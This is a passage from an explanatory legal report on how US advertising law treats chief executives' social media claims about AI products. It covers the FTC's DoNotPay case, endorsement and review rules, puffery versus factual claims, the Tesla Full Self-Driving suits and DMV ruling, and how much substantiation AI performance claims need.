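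A company can also adopt an outsider's words. DoNotPay's website quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as calling its robot lawyer's abilities "astonishingly similar" to what human lawyers do. According to the FTC, the quotation came from a high school student's opinion piece, published on a section of the newspaper's website where young people publish their own work. The student was not liable, but DoNotPay was using the praise to sell subscriptions.

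A claim can be hard to withdraw once a company has adopted it. In January 2022, Browder promised the State Bar of California that DoNotPay would stop calling its service the world's first robot lawyer. In June 2023, the company told the bar that it had removed the phrase from its website and related social media. The FTC cited exhibits as evidence that the company was still making the claim, including TikTok posts captured that August, app store listings captured in November and a web page about Denver parking tickets captured in April 2024.

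### Browder's Supreme Court offer

Browder's best-known remark is missing from the complaint. In early January 2023, he offered $1 million to any lawyer who would use DoNotPay's technology in a U.S. Supreme Court argument, according to the ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder*. The lawyer would wear an earpiece and let the bot argue the case. Browder made the offer on his own Twitter account.

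In paragraph 8 of its complaint, the FTC lists "social media accounts such as on X.com and TikTok" among the channels DoNotPay used for advertising, but it does not specify whose X account it means. None of the twelve exhibits is labeled as a post on X, and the only social media exhibit, Exhibit E, contains TikTok posts by the username donotpaylaw. The complaint also never mentions the Supreme Court offer. It would therefore be wrong to cite DoNotPay as a case in which the FTC relied on a chief executive's personal post.

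The FTC would have had a good argument that the offer was the company's. *A.I. chatbot lawyer backs away from first court case defense* (Hearing, 2023) quotes Browder as saying "we are making this serious offer", contingent on "us coming to a formal agreement". Later that month, he announced on Twitter that DoNotPay was postponing a plan to use its AI in traffic court and would concentrate on consumer rights, so subscribers who wanted to know what the service would offer had a practical reason to follow him. The legal news site Above the Law described the offer as an attempt "to gin up publicity", although that is a commentator's view of his motive.

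The offer's claim about the product is harder to identify. It implied great confidence in the AI, but it was addressed to lawyers with a Supreme Court case, while most of DoNotPay's customers had problems such as parking tickets. The FTC also didn't need the offer, since the website made more direct claims. Another of Browder's posts would have been a better candidate for a marketing claim, because it described something the technology had supposedly done. According to the ABA Journal, he claimed to have sent a police officer a subpoena written by AI for a traffic case. The post disappeared after Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal investigating the company, asked him who had signed the subpoena. Browder denies overhyping his technology and told the magazine that DoNotPay does not claim to have "some proprietary hidden AI technology".

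### Personal accounts as sales channels

A personal account can become a sales channel even if the company never republishes anything from it. Suppose the bookkeeping company's chief executive announces every new feature on the account first, hands out discount codes there and answers customers' questions about payroll. The marketing team drafts some of the posts, and the company tells customers on its website to follow the account for product news. The executive may have opened the account years before founding the company, but the company now does much of its advertising there. Elon Musk's promotion of Tesla on his own account is a familiar example. Securities regulators accept that a company can release news to investors through an executive's account if it has told investors to look there.

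This does not make every post on the account a company claim. The executive's views on an election remain personal, even if they appear between two product announcements. The subject of a post matters more than the time of day it was written. FTC staff give the example of someone who is paid for five hours a week to promote a conference and also answers questions about it on Twitter in their free time. They say the financial connection exists whether or not the person is being paid for a particular tweet, so posts endorsing the conference still need a disclosure. The example is about disclosure, but it suggests that a founder who posts about the product at midnight cannot easily claim to be off duty.

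### What "views are my own" changes

A "views are my own" line on a profile can help when an ordinary employee posts, because readers may not know whether the employee speaks for the company. Littler advises employers to require staff to post only their personal opinions and to make clear that they are not official spokespeople. Such a policy could support a company's argument that a data analyst who praised the bookkeeping agent was expressing a personal opinion.

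A "views are my own" disclaimer on a chief executive's profile changes very little. Readers who see "our agent closes your books every month" will not conclude that the company disagrees with the person who runs it, and the disclaimer does not turn a factual claim into an opinion. Many readers will also never see it. FTC staff say that naming an employer on a profile page is not an adequate disclosure because people who read only the post will miss it, and the same is true of a disclaimer there.

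A disclaimer may even make the post look more like an endorsement, by persuading readers that the executive is judging the product independently. Companies are liable for misleading endorsements too. A disclaimer does not protect the executive from personal liability under Section 5 either. It is most useful when the company has little at stake commercially, such as when the executive comments on immigration and the company does not want people to assume that it agrees.

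### What insiders have to disclose

The FTC has two sets of rules for insiders who praise their own products. The older set, *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), or the Endorsement Guides, explains how the agency applies Section 5. The guides do not have the force of law, but the FTC can bring a Section 5 case over practices inconsistent with them.

Under the Guides, an endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or experience of "a party other than the sponsoring advertiser". An endorser has to disclose any material connection to the seller, such as a job, a payment or a family tie, if it could affect how much weight people give the praise and a significant minority of the audience does not expect it. In one example, an employee of a robot manufacturer promotes its new product on a discussion board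 without revealing where they work. The employee should disclose the job, and the employer should train its staff. If the employer directed the posts or has reason to know about them, it should also monitor them.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) is binding. It took effect in October 2024, and courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations. Section 465.5 prohibits an officer or manager from writing a review or testimonial about the company's product without clearly and conspicuously disclosing their relationship to it. Officers include owners and executives. Managers are employees who supervise others in a managerial role, so the head of a research team at an AI company would probably count.

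An executive's duty to disclose ties to the company depends partly on where the praise appears. A consumer review is an evaluation submitted to a website, or part of one, dedicated to collecting such evaluations. An executive who rates the company's app in an app store must disclose the relationship, even if the executive is famous. A consumer testimonial is a promotional message that people are likely to take as the view or experience of someone who has used the product, and it can appear in an ordinary social media post. A testimonial needs no disclosure if the relationship is "otherwise clear to the audience". FTC staff say it can be clear when the audience already knows that the speaker is an executive, or when a video shows the person working in the company's offices.

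The disclosure can be short. Staff say that calling the product "my company's" could be adequate, and that words at the start of a text post would stand out enough. A disclosure that readers can see only by clicking a link or hovering over an icon does not satisfy the rule.

A little-known founder has more reason than a celebrity to state their connection to the company. The bookkeeping executive's followers may know who runs the company, but social media platforms also show posts to strangers, and FTC staff say that the expectations of people who don't follow the account matter too. To a stranger, "It closes your books every month by itself" could look like a tip from a satisfied customer. Starting with "my company's new agent" would prevent this mistake.

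The rule also covers praise that insiders arrange. An executive who asks employees or immediate relatives to write reviews must tell them to disclose the relationship. The company must not spread an insider's testimonial without a disclosure if it knew or should have known about the relationship. The law firm BCLP reads the rule as exempting employees' unsolicited social media posts (*What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Insider Reviews*). Officers and managers should not rely on that exemption, because the rule applies directly to what they write, whether or not anyone asked them to. In December 2025, the FTC included the ban on undisclosed insider praise in a template for warning letters to companies.

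### When the chief praises the product openly

If everyone knows that the speaker runs the company, the praise may not be a testimonial. The definition in the FTC's Guides suggests that it is not, because an endorsement has to appear to come from someone other than the advertiser. In one example, an announcer known only as a drug company's spokesperson praises a pain remedy, and this is not an endorsement because the announcer is speaking for the company. A chief executive who presents the bookkeeping agent on a stage under the company's logo is in much the same position.

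In another example, a professional racing driver praises tires in a commercial. The praise is an endorsement because viewers know the driver mainly as a racer and will assume that it reflects personal belief. Some AI leaders were well-known scientists before they founded companies. If one of them writes, "In thirty years of research I have never seen a system this reliable," readers may take it as an expert's judgment as well as a sales pitch.

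The FTC's 2024 rule makes the question harder because it is written as if officers can give consumer testimonials. Its exception for relationships that are already clear would have little purpose if an open relationship always kept praise from being a testimonial. The best way to reconcile the two texts is probably to look at what the executive says. "Our agent closes your books" is the company describing its product. "I use it for my own household accounts, and it has never made a mistake" describes the experience of a user who also runs the company, so it can be a testimonial even though no further disclosure is necessary. If the executive has never used the agent for household accounts, the statement could also violate a separate part of the rule, which prohibits businesses from creating testimonials that misrepresent someone's experience.

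A false statement that the agent closes the books unaided is a problem for the company under either classification, because the Guides say that an endorsement may not make any claim that would be deceptive if the advertiser made it directly. Disclosing the executive's job does not make the claim true, and it gives readers good reason to treat the post as the company's. An executive who hides the job risks a separate violation.

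### Reposting a customer's praise

Suppose a dentist who pays for the bookkeeping agent writes on social media, "Fired my accountant in March. Zero mistakes since." The dentist's only connection to the company is buying its product, so the company is not responsible for the post. In an FTC example, a dog owner praises a new dog food online. That post is not an endorsement, but if the owner submits a review to the manufacturer's website and the manufacturer highlights it on the homepage, the featured review is an endorsement.

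The company would also adopt the dentist's claim if it shared the post on its official account. If the chief executive shares it from a personal account, a customer or the FTC would first have to connect that account to the company, through the executive's authority or how the account is used. That should not be difficult if the executive adds, "This is what our customers are seeing."

The company then needs support for what the dentist wrote. FTC staff say people usually take a customer's specific results to mean they can expect the same. An advertiser therefore needs proof that the results are typical, or must clearly disclose what customers generally experience. A disclaimer such as "Results not typical" is not enough. If most of the company's customers have to correct the agent's work every month, sharing the dentist's claim of "zero mistakes" would mislead potential buyers even if it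 was true.

Praise can also go out of date. In an example from the Guides, a contractor endorses a house paint on social media, and the manufacturer later changes the formula. The old post can stay up if its date is clear, but if the manufacturer shares it again, it needs to confirm that the contractor still holds the same view about the new paint. This example matters for AI companies because they may replace the model behind a product several times a year, and a customer's praise for one version is weak evidence about the next.

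The customer may also have a connection to the company that readers would not expect. For example, the company may have given the dentist a year's free subscription in the hope of a favorable post. In another of the FTC's examples, a tennis player has an endorsement contract with the clinic that performed the player's eye surgery, and the clinic reposts the player's praise for the surgery. The clinic has to disclose the relationship clearly in its repost, even if the player disclosed it in the original.

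Praise from another company's leader can require more. The Guides treat the president of a cleaning service who recommends a cleanser as an expert, because people expect someone in that business to know about cleaning products. The head of an accounting firm who praises the bookkeeping agent would probably count as an expert too. The firm would have to actually use the agent, and any claim that the agent was better than rival products would have to be based on experience with those products.

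### Decisions by the National Advertising Division

The advertising industry also regulates itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs. The NAD reviews claims on its own initiative or after a challenge, often from a competitor. Compliance is voluntary and the decisions do not bind courts, but if a company refuses to take part or to follow the NAD's recommendations, the NAD refers it to agencies such as the FTC.

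The NAD does not appear to have published a decision about a chief executive's own post. BBB National Programs' *Digital Advertising Digest* (2025) lists none, and most of the endorsement cases it covers involve influencers. The closest decisions concern companies that repeated other people's praise. In a 2024 case about Wonderbelly antacids, the NAD recommended that the manufacturer disclose influencers' connections to the brand when reposting their content.

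In a 2025 case, the National Advertising Division (NAD) considered LinkedIn posts in which the medical testing company Agendia featured a doctor who supported its test. She was not a paid endorser, but she had other ties to the company, including travel reimbursement for an annual meeting. The NAD reasoned that Agendia had associated itself with her praise when it "amplified her statements on its social media", and recommended that it disclose the connection, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Agendia Disclose Material Connection to Doctor*. The NAD was also concerned that potential patients on LinkedIn might not expect such a connection, even if other doctors might, according to the legal note *NAD Considers Material Connection Disclosures on LinkedIn* (2025). An AI executive who writes for engineers on LinkedIn can likewise expect some buyers without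 technical knowledge to read the post.

In a November 2025 case about the cleaning products company Blueland, the NAD declined to review posts by influencers who had no material connection to the company, because their statements were not Blueland's advertising. A chief executive has about as close a connection to a company as anyone can have. ANA (2024) notes that the NAD treated statements on a Bayer HealthCare website as advertising even though the site was aimed mainly at investors. On that reasoning, an AI company would struggle to argue that its chief executive's product claims were not advertising merely because they appeared on a page for investors.

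## Telling factual claims from exaggeration and prediction

A company that cannot disown its chief executive's post can still argue that nobody should have taken it literally. Sellers may legally boast ("puffery"), and a case that rests only on puffery fails whether or not the boast was true. Executives' opinions and predictions are harder to judge, because a statement about what someone believes or expects can still mislead readers about the product on sale today.

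### When praise is too vague

Courts look at how specific a statement is, whether anyone could measure it, and whether a reasonable buyer would rely on it. A statement that meets one of these tests usually meets the others. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute between sellers of turfgrass seed, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery but the promise of 50 percent less mowing as a factual claim. A tester can check the mowing claim by planting two lawns and counting how often each one needs cutting.

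A claim can be measurable without containing a number. In *Castrol v. Pennzoil* (1993), another federal appeals court refused to treat as puffery the claim that Pennzoil outperformed any leading motor oil against viscosity breakdown. Viscosity breakdown is the thinning of oil in use, and engineers can test for it. A claim that does contain a number can still be an exaggeration. If the bookkeeping company's chief executive writes that the agent is "a thousand times smarter than your accountant", readers will not take the number as a measurement.

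Vague words can also take on a factual meaning from their context. Papa John's used the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In a suit by Pizza Hut, the Fifth Circuit held in 2000 that the slogan alone was opinion, but that it became a factual claim once Papa John's ran advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what people bought. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), which concerned a children's snack whose packaging pictured fruits that were not in it. The word "nutritious" might have been puffery by itself, but the court declined to dismiss it as puffery because it contributed to the misleading impression the packaging gave.

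Calling the bookkeeping agent "the best colleague you'll ever have" is therefore safe as a lone remark, but less safe at the top of a thread if the next post is a chart comparing the agent's error rate with that of human bookkeepers. Readers will then take "best" as a summary of the chart.

A founder's reputation for optimism doesn't tell readers which specific claims to ignore. Companies sometimes argue that everyone knows founders exaggerate, so a reasonable buyer discounts whatever they write. The FTC's 1983 letter on deception partly supports this argument, because it says the agency generally will not pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But someone who knows that a founder is excitable may dismiss "revolutionary" and still believe that the agent handles payroll in all fifty states.

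### Opinions that imply facts

A claim can be legally deceptive even if the speaker adds "I think" to it. According to the FTC's letter, an opinion may be deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold it, if it misrepresents the speaker's qualifications or the basis for the opinion, or if the audience reasonably takes it as an implied statement of fact.

The Supreme Court addressed the same problem for investors in *Omnicare* (2015), using the example of a company that writes, "We believe our conduct is lawful." If the company has never consulted a lawyer, the statement can mislead even though the belief is sincere, because an investor would assume that the company had made some legal inquiry. *Omnicare* is a securities case and does not govern consumer claims, but its reasoning applies easily to them. When the head of the bookkeeping company writes, "I think it's ready to replace your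 accountant," readers will assume that the company has tested the agent on real accounts, because they know that the chief executive can arrange such tests. Readers cannot test the agent themselves before subscribing.

How much evidence an opinion implies depends on what the speaker discloses. Someone who says "I ran my own household accounts through it for a month and I'm convinced" shows readers how thin the evidence is, so they can judge it for themselves. If a speaker with access to all the company's test results says only "I'm convinced", the remark implies much stronger evidence.

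### Predictions as claims about the present

A prediction can be deceptive if it misrepresents present facts, but not merely because it turns out wrong. The Ninth Circuit identified three facts that a projection implies in *In re Apple Computer Securities Litigation* (1989), an investor suit over Apple's optimism about a new computer and disk drive. They are that the speaker genuinely believes the projection, has a reasonable basis for it, and knows of no undisclosed facts that seriously undermine it. Securities law has since developed its own rules for opinions and a statutory safe harbor for some predictions, but the three implied facts are still useful for analyzing promises to consumers.

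Suppose the chief executive posts, "By next year it will do your taxes." If nobody at the company is working on a tax feature, the post misrepresents the company's plans. If a team is working on it but the engineers have said it needs three more years, the date has no basis. Or the company might need government authorization to file returns for customers and have never applied for it, an obstacle the chief executive knew about and readers did not. In each case, the false part of the prediction was already false on the day of the post.

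How much the speaker's state of mind matters depends on the law. California's Civil Code treats a promise made with no intention of keeping it as a form of deceit, so a founder who meant to build the tax feature has not committed that kind of fraud, even if the schedule was unrealistic. Negligent misrepresentation requires less and can cover someone who states a falsehood without reasonable grounds for believing it. The founder's sincerity is not a defense under the FTC's deception test.

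### The Tesla buyers' case

Tesla buyers tested these rules in a federal suit in San Francisco. Thomas LoSavio bought a Model S in early 2017 and paid $8,000 extra for two driver-assistance software packages, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but the car never drove itself. Tesla argued that full self-driving was a long-term aspirational goal and that failing to reach such a goal is not fraud.

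LoSavio initially lost for a different reason. Gilliam (2023), in *Matsko v. Tesla, Inc., et al*, explained that LoSavio's claims had deadlines of two to four years, and he had sued more than five years after buying the car. LoSavio replied that Tesla had kept assuring the public that the technology was coming soon. The judge answered that LoSavio could presumably have noticed the software's limits each time he drove. Customers who buy because of a promise may therefore wait for the feature until it is too late to sue over it. The judge allowed LoSavio to amend his complaint, and he later alleged that he had discovered the fraud only in April 2022.

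Judge Rita Lin ruled on the amended complaint on May 15, 2024. At that stage a court assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so she did not decide whether Tesla had deceived anyone. She dismissed the warranty claims. She allowed the fraud and negligence claims, and related claims under California's consumer statutes, to continue only to the extent that they rested on two statements Musk made at a press conference in October 2016.

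The first claim was that every car leaving the factory already had the hardware for full self-driving. Musk called this "Level 5", the top of an industry scale, at which a car needs no driver. Tesla published versions of the claim on its website and in a newsletter, where it wrote that its vehicles "now have full self-driving hardware", as Claims Journal (2024) reported. LoSavio alleged that he read the claim on the website before buying, and he gave specific reasons why it was false. Lin wrote that if Tesla meant hardware sufficient for high or full automation, the complaint "plainly alleges sufficient falsity", according to Carrier Management (2024).

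Tesla's argument about an aspirational goal does little to answer this claim. The software might be an aspiration, but the cameras and computer were in the car on the day LoSavio paid for it, so whether they were adequate was already a matter of fact. Tesla has a better argument that it could have been wrong in good faith, because nobody can be certain what hardware is enough for a task until someone has written software that performs it. Musk later told investors that Tesla would have to replace the "hardware 3" computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving, and those computers were more powerful than the 2016 version. His admission supports the allegation that the original claim was false, but it does not show what Tesla knew in 2016.

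An AI company makes the same kind of claim when its chief executive writes that a model "already has the ability" to do something and that the company only has to switch it on. The remark describes a product that people are paying for now, even though it sounds like a preview.

In the second statement, Musk said he felt "pretty good about this goal" of demonstrating a trip from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" by the end of 2017. Although he called it a goal, the court found that LoSavio had properly alleged that Musk misrepresented the car's ability to make the trip by then, and that LoSavio had relied on this before buying, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Stay ADvised* (2024). LoSavio's claims about developments at an "unspecified time" failed because he had not alleged that Tesla promised full autonomy on any particular timeline, or that it knew the timeline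 was unrealistic.

The deadline mattered because the court could compare it with what Tesla knew. "Self-driving is coming" is consistent with almost any state of the engineering, but "by the end of next year" is consistent with only some, and a buyer can ask for the internal schedules to check.

Musk's later replies on his personal Twitter account contain more factual claims than they might appear to. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025) quotes several of them. In May 2017, when someone asked about the coast-to-coast demonstration, Musk answered that it was "[s]till on for end of year" and "[j]ust software limited", and that any Tesla built since the previous October would be able to do it. He confirmed a plan with a date, implied that software was the only obstacle, and made a claim about cars that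 customers already owned. A court could test all three against the company's records without deciding whether a prediction can be false.

The same order describes another possible obstacle, LoSavio's evidence that Tesla had never applied to California for permission to deploy even a Level 3 vehicle, a necessary step toward approval of a fully self-driving one. Tesla's promotional material suggested that full self-driving had to wait for validation and regulatory approval. If LoSavio's evidence is right, readers could reasonably have thought that Tesla was waiting for regulators when it had not yet applied to them. No court has found that this was fraud, but a fact like this can make an optimistic prediction misleading.

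The claim based on a demonstration video did not go forward. Tesla's website had shown a video of one of its cars driving autonomously from about October 2016, but Lin limited the case to the hardware and cross-country statements. Basing a claim on a video is harder than basing one on a sentence, because the video shows one car on one route and the buyer has to explain what it conveyed about the car for sale. The buyer must also have watched the video and bought the car because of it. The court's later account of what LoSavio said had misled him includes the two statements but not the video. A clip of an AI agent at work raises the same difficulty unless the chief executive adds a caption such as "Every customer can do this today."

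The Ninth Circuit later decertified the buyers' classes, in October 2026, because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the hardware statement. That decision did not concern the line between fact and puffery.

Investors who sued over Musk's statements about the same technology did worse. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reported that another judge of the same court dismissed their suit, finding most of the remarks too general, not false when made, or covered by the safe harbor for predictions. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in December 2025. The investors had taken Musk to mean that the technology drove more safely than people do. The appeals judges noted that Tesla had also said its cars needed a fully attentive driver. Bloomberg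 Law's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) quotes their conclusion that Musk meant only that "a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it".

This is a generous reading of an executive's words, and other companies will want to use it. The bookkeeping company could argue that "fewer mistakes than an accountant" meant an accountant using the agent, since its website tells customers to have someone check the output. That argument might work for a post containing only those words, but it cannot work for "You don't need an accountant for this any more", because the narrower meaning requires an accountant. The decision is also unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and consumer law has no equivalent of the safe harbor that protected some of Musk's predictions.

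### Product names and the California DMV

A product's name can also mislead, and a company repeats it more often than any other claim. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

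Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported that Tesla's lawyers defended the company by pointing to numerous disclosures that drivers had to supervise the features. They also argued that "capability" described what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, rather than what they could already do. Administrative Law Judge Juliet Cox refused in June 2024 to dismiss the case before the DMV presented its evidence, and a five-day hearing followed in July 2025.

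In December 2025, the California DMV adopted an administrative law judge's conclusion that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and violated state law, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Carscoops reports that the judge thought a reasonable consumer would expect Full Self-Driving Capability to work without constant attention, an expectation that was wrong both technically and legally. The judge wrote that the name "Autopilot" "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

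Companies often miss the difference between vague and ambiguous words. The puffery defense protects vague words, which assert nothing definite, but not ambiguous words that have several definite meanings, one of which is false. A pilot may take "Autopilot" to mean a system that still needs watching, while a car buyer may think it means the car can steer itself home. The second meaning is specific, and it was untrue of Tesla's cars.

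The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the DMV confirmed on February 17 in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla would keep both licenses.

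In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, Tesla nonetheless asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate an order that it says "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argues, among other things, that the DMV never proved that the names had confused consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. If the court agrees, agencies may need surveys or other evidence of what buyers understood, at least for names with an innocent meaning. The argument looks stronger for "Autopilot" than for "Full Self-Driving", whose ordinary meaning is hard to mistake.

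The DMV does not license bookkeeping software, but the reasoning in the Tesla case could still help a California customer who sued over an agent called "AutoAccountant". Courts applying the state's consumer statutes also consider what a reasonable consumer would understand. A founder who uses such a name in a post repeats any claim the name implies. Adding "(Supervised)" to the name, as Tesla did, corrects the claim better than a warning in the terms of service, because readers see it whenever they see the claim.

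### The vocabulary of AI

Many of the words AI executives favor have both a loose sense and a measurable one, so the same word can be puffery in one post and a factual claim in another.

| Expression | Probably puffery or opinion | Probably a factual claim |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | "This feels like AGI" | "It meets our published definition of AGI" |
| PhD-level | "Like having a PhD in your pocket" | "Outscores accounting PhDs on this exam" |
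| Autonomous | "A new era of autonomous finance" | "Closes your books with no human input" |
| Hallucination-free | "Say goodbye to hallucinations" in a slogan about AI's future | "Our reports are hallucination-free" |
| Best model | "The best model we've ever made" | "The most accurate model on this benchmark today" |
| Solves | "We're solving accounting" | "It solved all 500 test cases" |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the hardest of these terms to define, because researchers do not agree on what would count. A court could well treat a bare announcement that a company has reached AGI as opinion. That changes if the company has committed itself to a definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A claim to have met that definition is still difficult to measure, but it can be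 false. A company selling office software also has to consider ambiguity, since a buyer may reasonably think that a product with general intelligence can do any ordinary office job.

"PhD-level" is similarly ambiguous. It could refer to exam questions, original research, or the judgment of someone with years of training. By citing a benchmark score, a company clarifies which sense it means and gives readers a number to check. It also implies that the exam is relevant to the customer's work. Few small firms care about exam results for their own sake, so they will assume the exam is relevant to keeping their books, and a true score can mislead them if it isn't.

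The car industry has a settled scale for autonomy, which is why Musk's "Level 5" was so specific. Software agents have no equally accepted scale, but it is fairly easy to test whether an agent is "autonomous" at a particular task. If a person has to approve every entry, the agent is not closing the books autonomously, even if the word might mean something else in a speech about the future of finance.

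"Hallucination-free" is the least open to interpretation, because one invented invoice disproves it. The company could argue that nobody takes the phrase literally because everybody knows AI makes mistakes, but the National Advertising Division rejected a milder reading of some Unilever antiperspirant advertisements. Procter & Gamble argued that the advertisements promised to prevent underarm sweat completely, even during intense workouts, while Unilever said they promised effective sweat reduction and no visible sweat marks. The division sided with Procter & Gamble, citing phrases like "we have no sweat stains" and images of stain-free athletes. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the division often treats claims that seem absolute as absolute. Buyers have even more reason to take "hallucination-free" literally, since they want accounting software that doesn't invent figures.

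Calling a product the "best model" without saying more is ordinary boasting. The claim becomes factual, as the motor oil claim did, when the speaker names the quality in which the product is best. "Best for bookkeeping" falls between boasting and fact, and a court would probably look at whether the rest of the post offered a comparison. Adding a benchmark and a date makes the claim checkable, but a rival may release a better model the following week. An executive who keeps the post pinned after that is still making a claim that is no longer true.

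What "solves" means can depend on the audience. To a mathematician, an open problem is solved when there is a complete proof, so "our model solved it" is a strict factual claim. A hardware store owner might take "solves bookkeeping" to mean only that bookkeeping becomes easier. If the chief executive adds that customers "never have to look at a ledger again", the owner has good reason to expect more.

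The bookkeeping post uses none of these fashionable words, and both of its sentences make factual claims. "You don't need an accountant for this any more" sounds like advice, but it would be very odd advice unless the agent could do the accountant's part of the job. Subscribers relied on that implied claim when they paid, though the company might call the sentence the chief executive's opinion.

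## What proof a claim about AI needs

Both sentences of the bookkeeping post make factual claims, so the company needs evidence for them before the chief executive posts. The FTC can win by showing that the company had no good grounds for saying that the agent works, without proving that the agent fails.

### The substantiation rule

When a seller makes an objective claim about a product, buyers assume that the seller has some basis for it. A post that says an AI agent "closes your books every month by itself" therefore also implies that the company has a basis for saying so. If the company has none, the implied claim is false and the post is deceptive, even if the agent turns out to work perfectly.

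The rule goes back to a 1972 FTC decision about Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment that Pfizer had advertised as anesthetizing the nerves in sunburned skin. The Commission reasoned that a manufacturer can test such a claim far more easily than a shopper can. It dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but kept the rule. To decide how much evidence a seller needs, the FTC weighs six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors:

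1. **The type of claim.** A specific promise to do a whole job unaided needs more support than a modest one to help with it.
2. **The type of product.** Claims about health and safety need the most support. Bookkeeping software is less dangerous than a drug, but its buyers often can't judge its work for themselves.
3. **The consequences of a false claim.** A firm that dismisses its accountant because of the post could face tax penalties.
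4. **The benefits of a truthful claim.** If the agent does work, small firms could save a lot of money, so the FTC has a reason not to set the bar impossibly high.
5. **The cost of developing the evidence.** The company can run the agent on books that accountants have already closed and compare the results, which is cheap.
6. **What experts in the field consider reasonable.** Accountants and people who evaluate AI systems would both have a view here.

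For the bookkeeping post, only the fourth factor clearly favors the company, and the low cost of testing weakens it. The company would probably need to run a test on the accounts of many ordinary small firms and record how often a person had to step in, since a few impressive demonstrations would not be enough.

The substantiation rule mainly helps the government. Customers and competitors generally have to prove that a claim is false or misleading, not just that the seller lacked evidence for it. In a 2003 case about homeopathic remedies, a California appeals court held that private plaintiffs could not make the seller prove its advertising claims, although public officials can demand the evidence. The bookkeeping company's customers would therefore need their own proof that the agent fails, such as invoices from the accountants who corrected its work. A competitor has an easier task if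 the seller has cited tests. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a federal appeals court held that a competitor can win by showing that the tests do not prove the seller's claim.

### Claims that cite tests

"It can do your accounts" describes what the product does without citing evidence, so the Pfizer factors determine how much proof the company needs. "Our tests show 95% accuracy" also cites proof, which makes it an establishment claim, and the company must have the proof it cites. If its tests showed 91%, or if an engineer estimated the figure, the claim is false when the company makes it, however well the product performs for customers.

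If an establishment claim doesn't specify the tests, as in "testing proves it works," the seller must have enough evidence to satisfy experts in the relevant field. POM Wonderful's case shows how demanding this can be. POM told consumers that clinical studies supported its claims about disease, and it had spent more than $35 million on research. The Commission found that medical experts would expect randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to the product or a placebo and compare the results. One of POM's main heart studies had only 19 patients. A prostate cancer study followed 46 men but had no control group, so nobody could tell how they would have done without the juice.

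The D.C. Circuit agreed that POM's claims needed trials of this kind. The Commission had ordered POM to have at least two such trials before making any further claim about treating or preventing disease. The court reduced this to one because it thought a blanket demand for a second trial could keep truthful and useful information from consumers. An AI company could use the same argument against an order requiring very expensive tests.

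No method of testing AI is as widely accepted among experts as the clinical trial is among doctors. But some questions would come up in almost any dispute. Had the model already seen the test material during training? Did the test accounts resemble those of ordinary customers, with missing receipts and mislabeled payments? Did anyone correct the agent along the way, or run it several times and keep the best answer? A claim that an agent can replace an accountant also calls for a comparison with accountants doing the same work, which is the equivalent of the control group missing in POM's case.

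The company also has to be clear about what it measured. Suppose the agent gets 95 percent of individual entries right. A small firm with 200 entries a month can then expect about ten errors every month. If errors occur independently, the chance of a month with none is 0.95 to the 200th power, or roughly 1 in 28,000. Even at 99.9 percent per entry, almost one month in five would contain a mistake. A test could therefore support "95% accuracy" and also disprove "You don't need an accountant for this any more."

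A small test leaves the true success rate uncertain. If an AI agent closes the books correctly for 95 of 100 firms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent. The company's chief executive can accurately say that the agent succeeded for 95 of the 100 firms tested. Saying "It works for 95% of small businesses" also assumes that those firms were typical and that the result would hold for thousands of others.

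### The FTC's advice on AI claims

FTC staff applied these rules to AI in a blog post on February 27, 2023. According to Cooley's *FTC warns to keep your AI claims in check*, the staff wrote that AI tools must "work as advertised" and called artificial intelligence "a marketing term" that advertisers should not abuse. The post covered four areas, which Fenwick's *FTC issues guidance on claims about AI powered products* lists and which the staff put to companies as questions:

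- **Are you exaggerating what the product can do?** The staff warned that a performance claim can be deceptive if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions.
- **Are you promising that it does something better than a product without AI?** A company needs proof of the comparison, and if it can't get any, it should not make the claim.
- **Are you aware of the risks?** A company cannot excuse a failure by blaming an outside developer, or by calling the technology a black box that it did not know how to test.
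- **Does the product actually use AI?** Using an AI tool during development does not put AI in the product.

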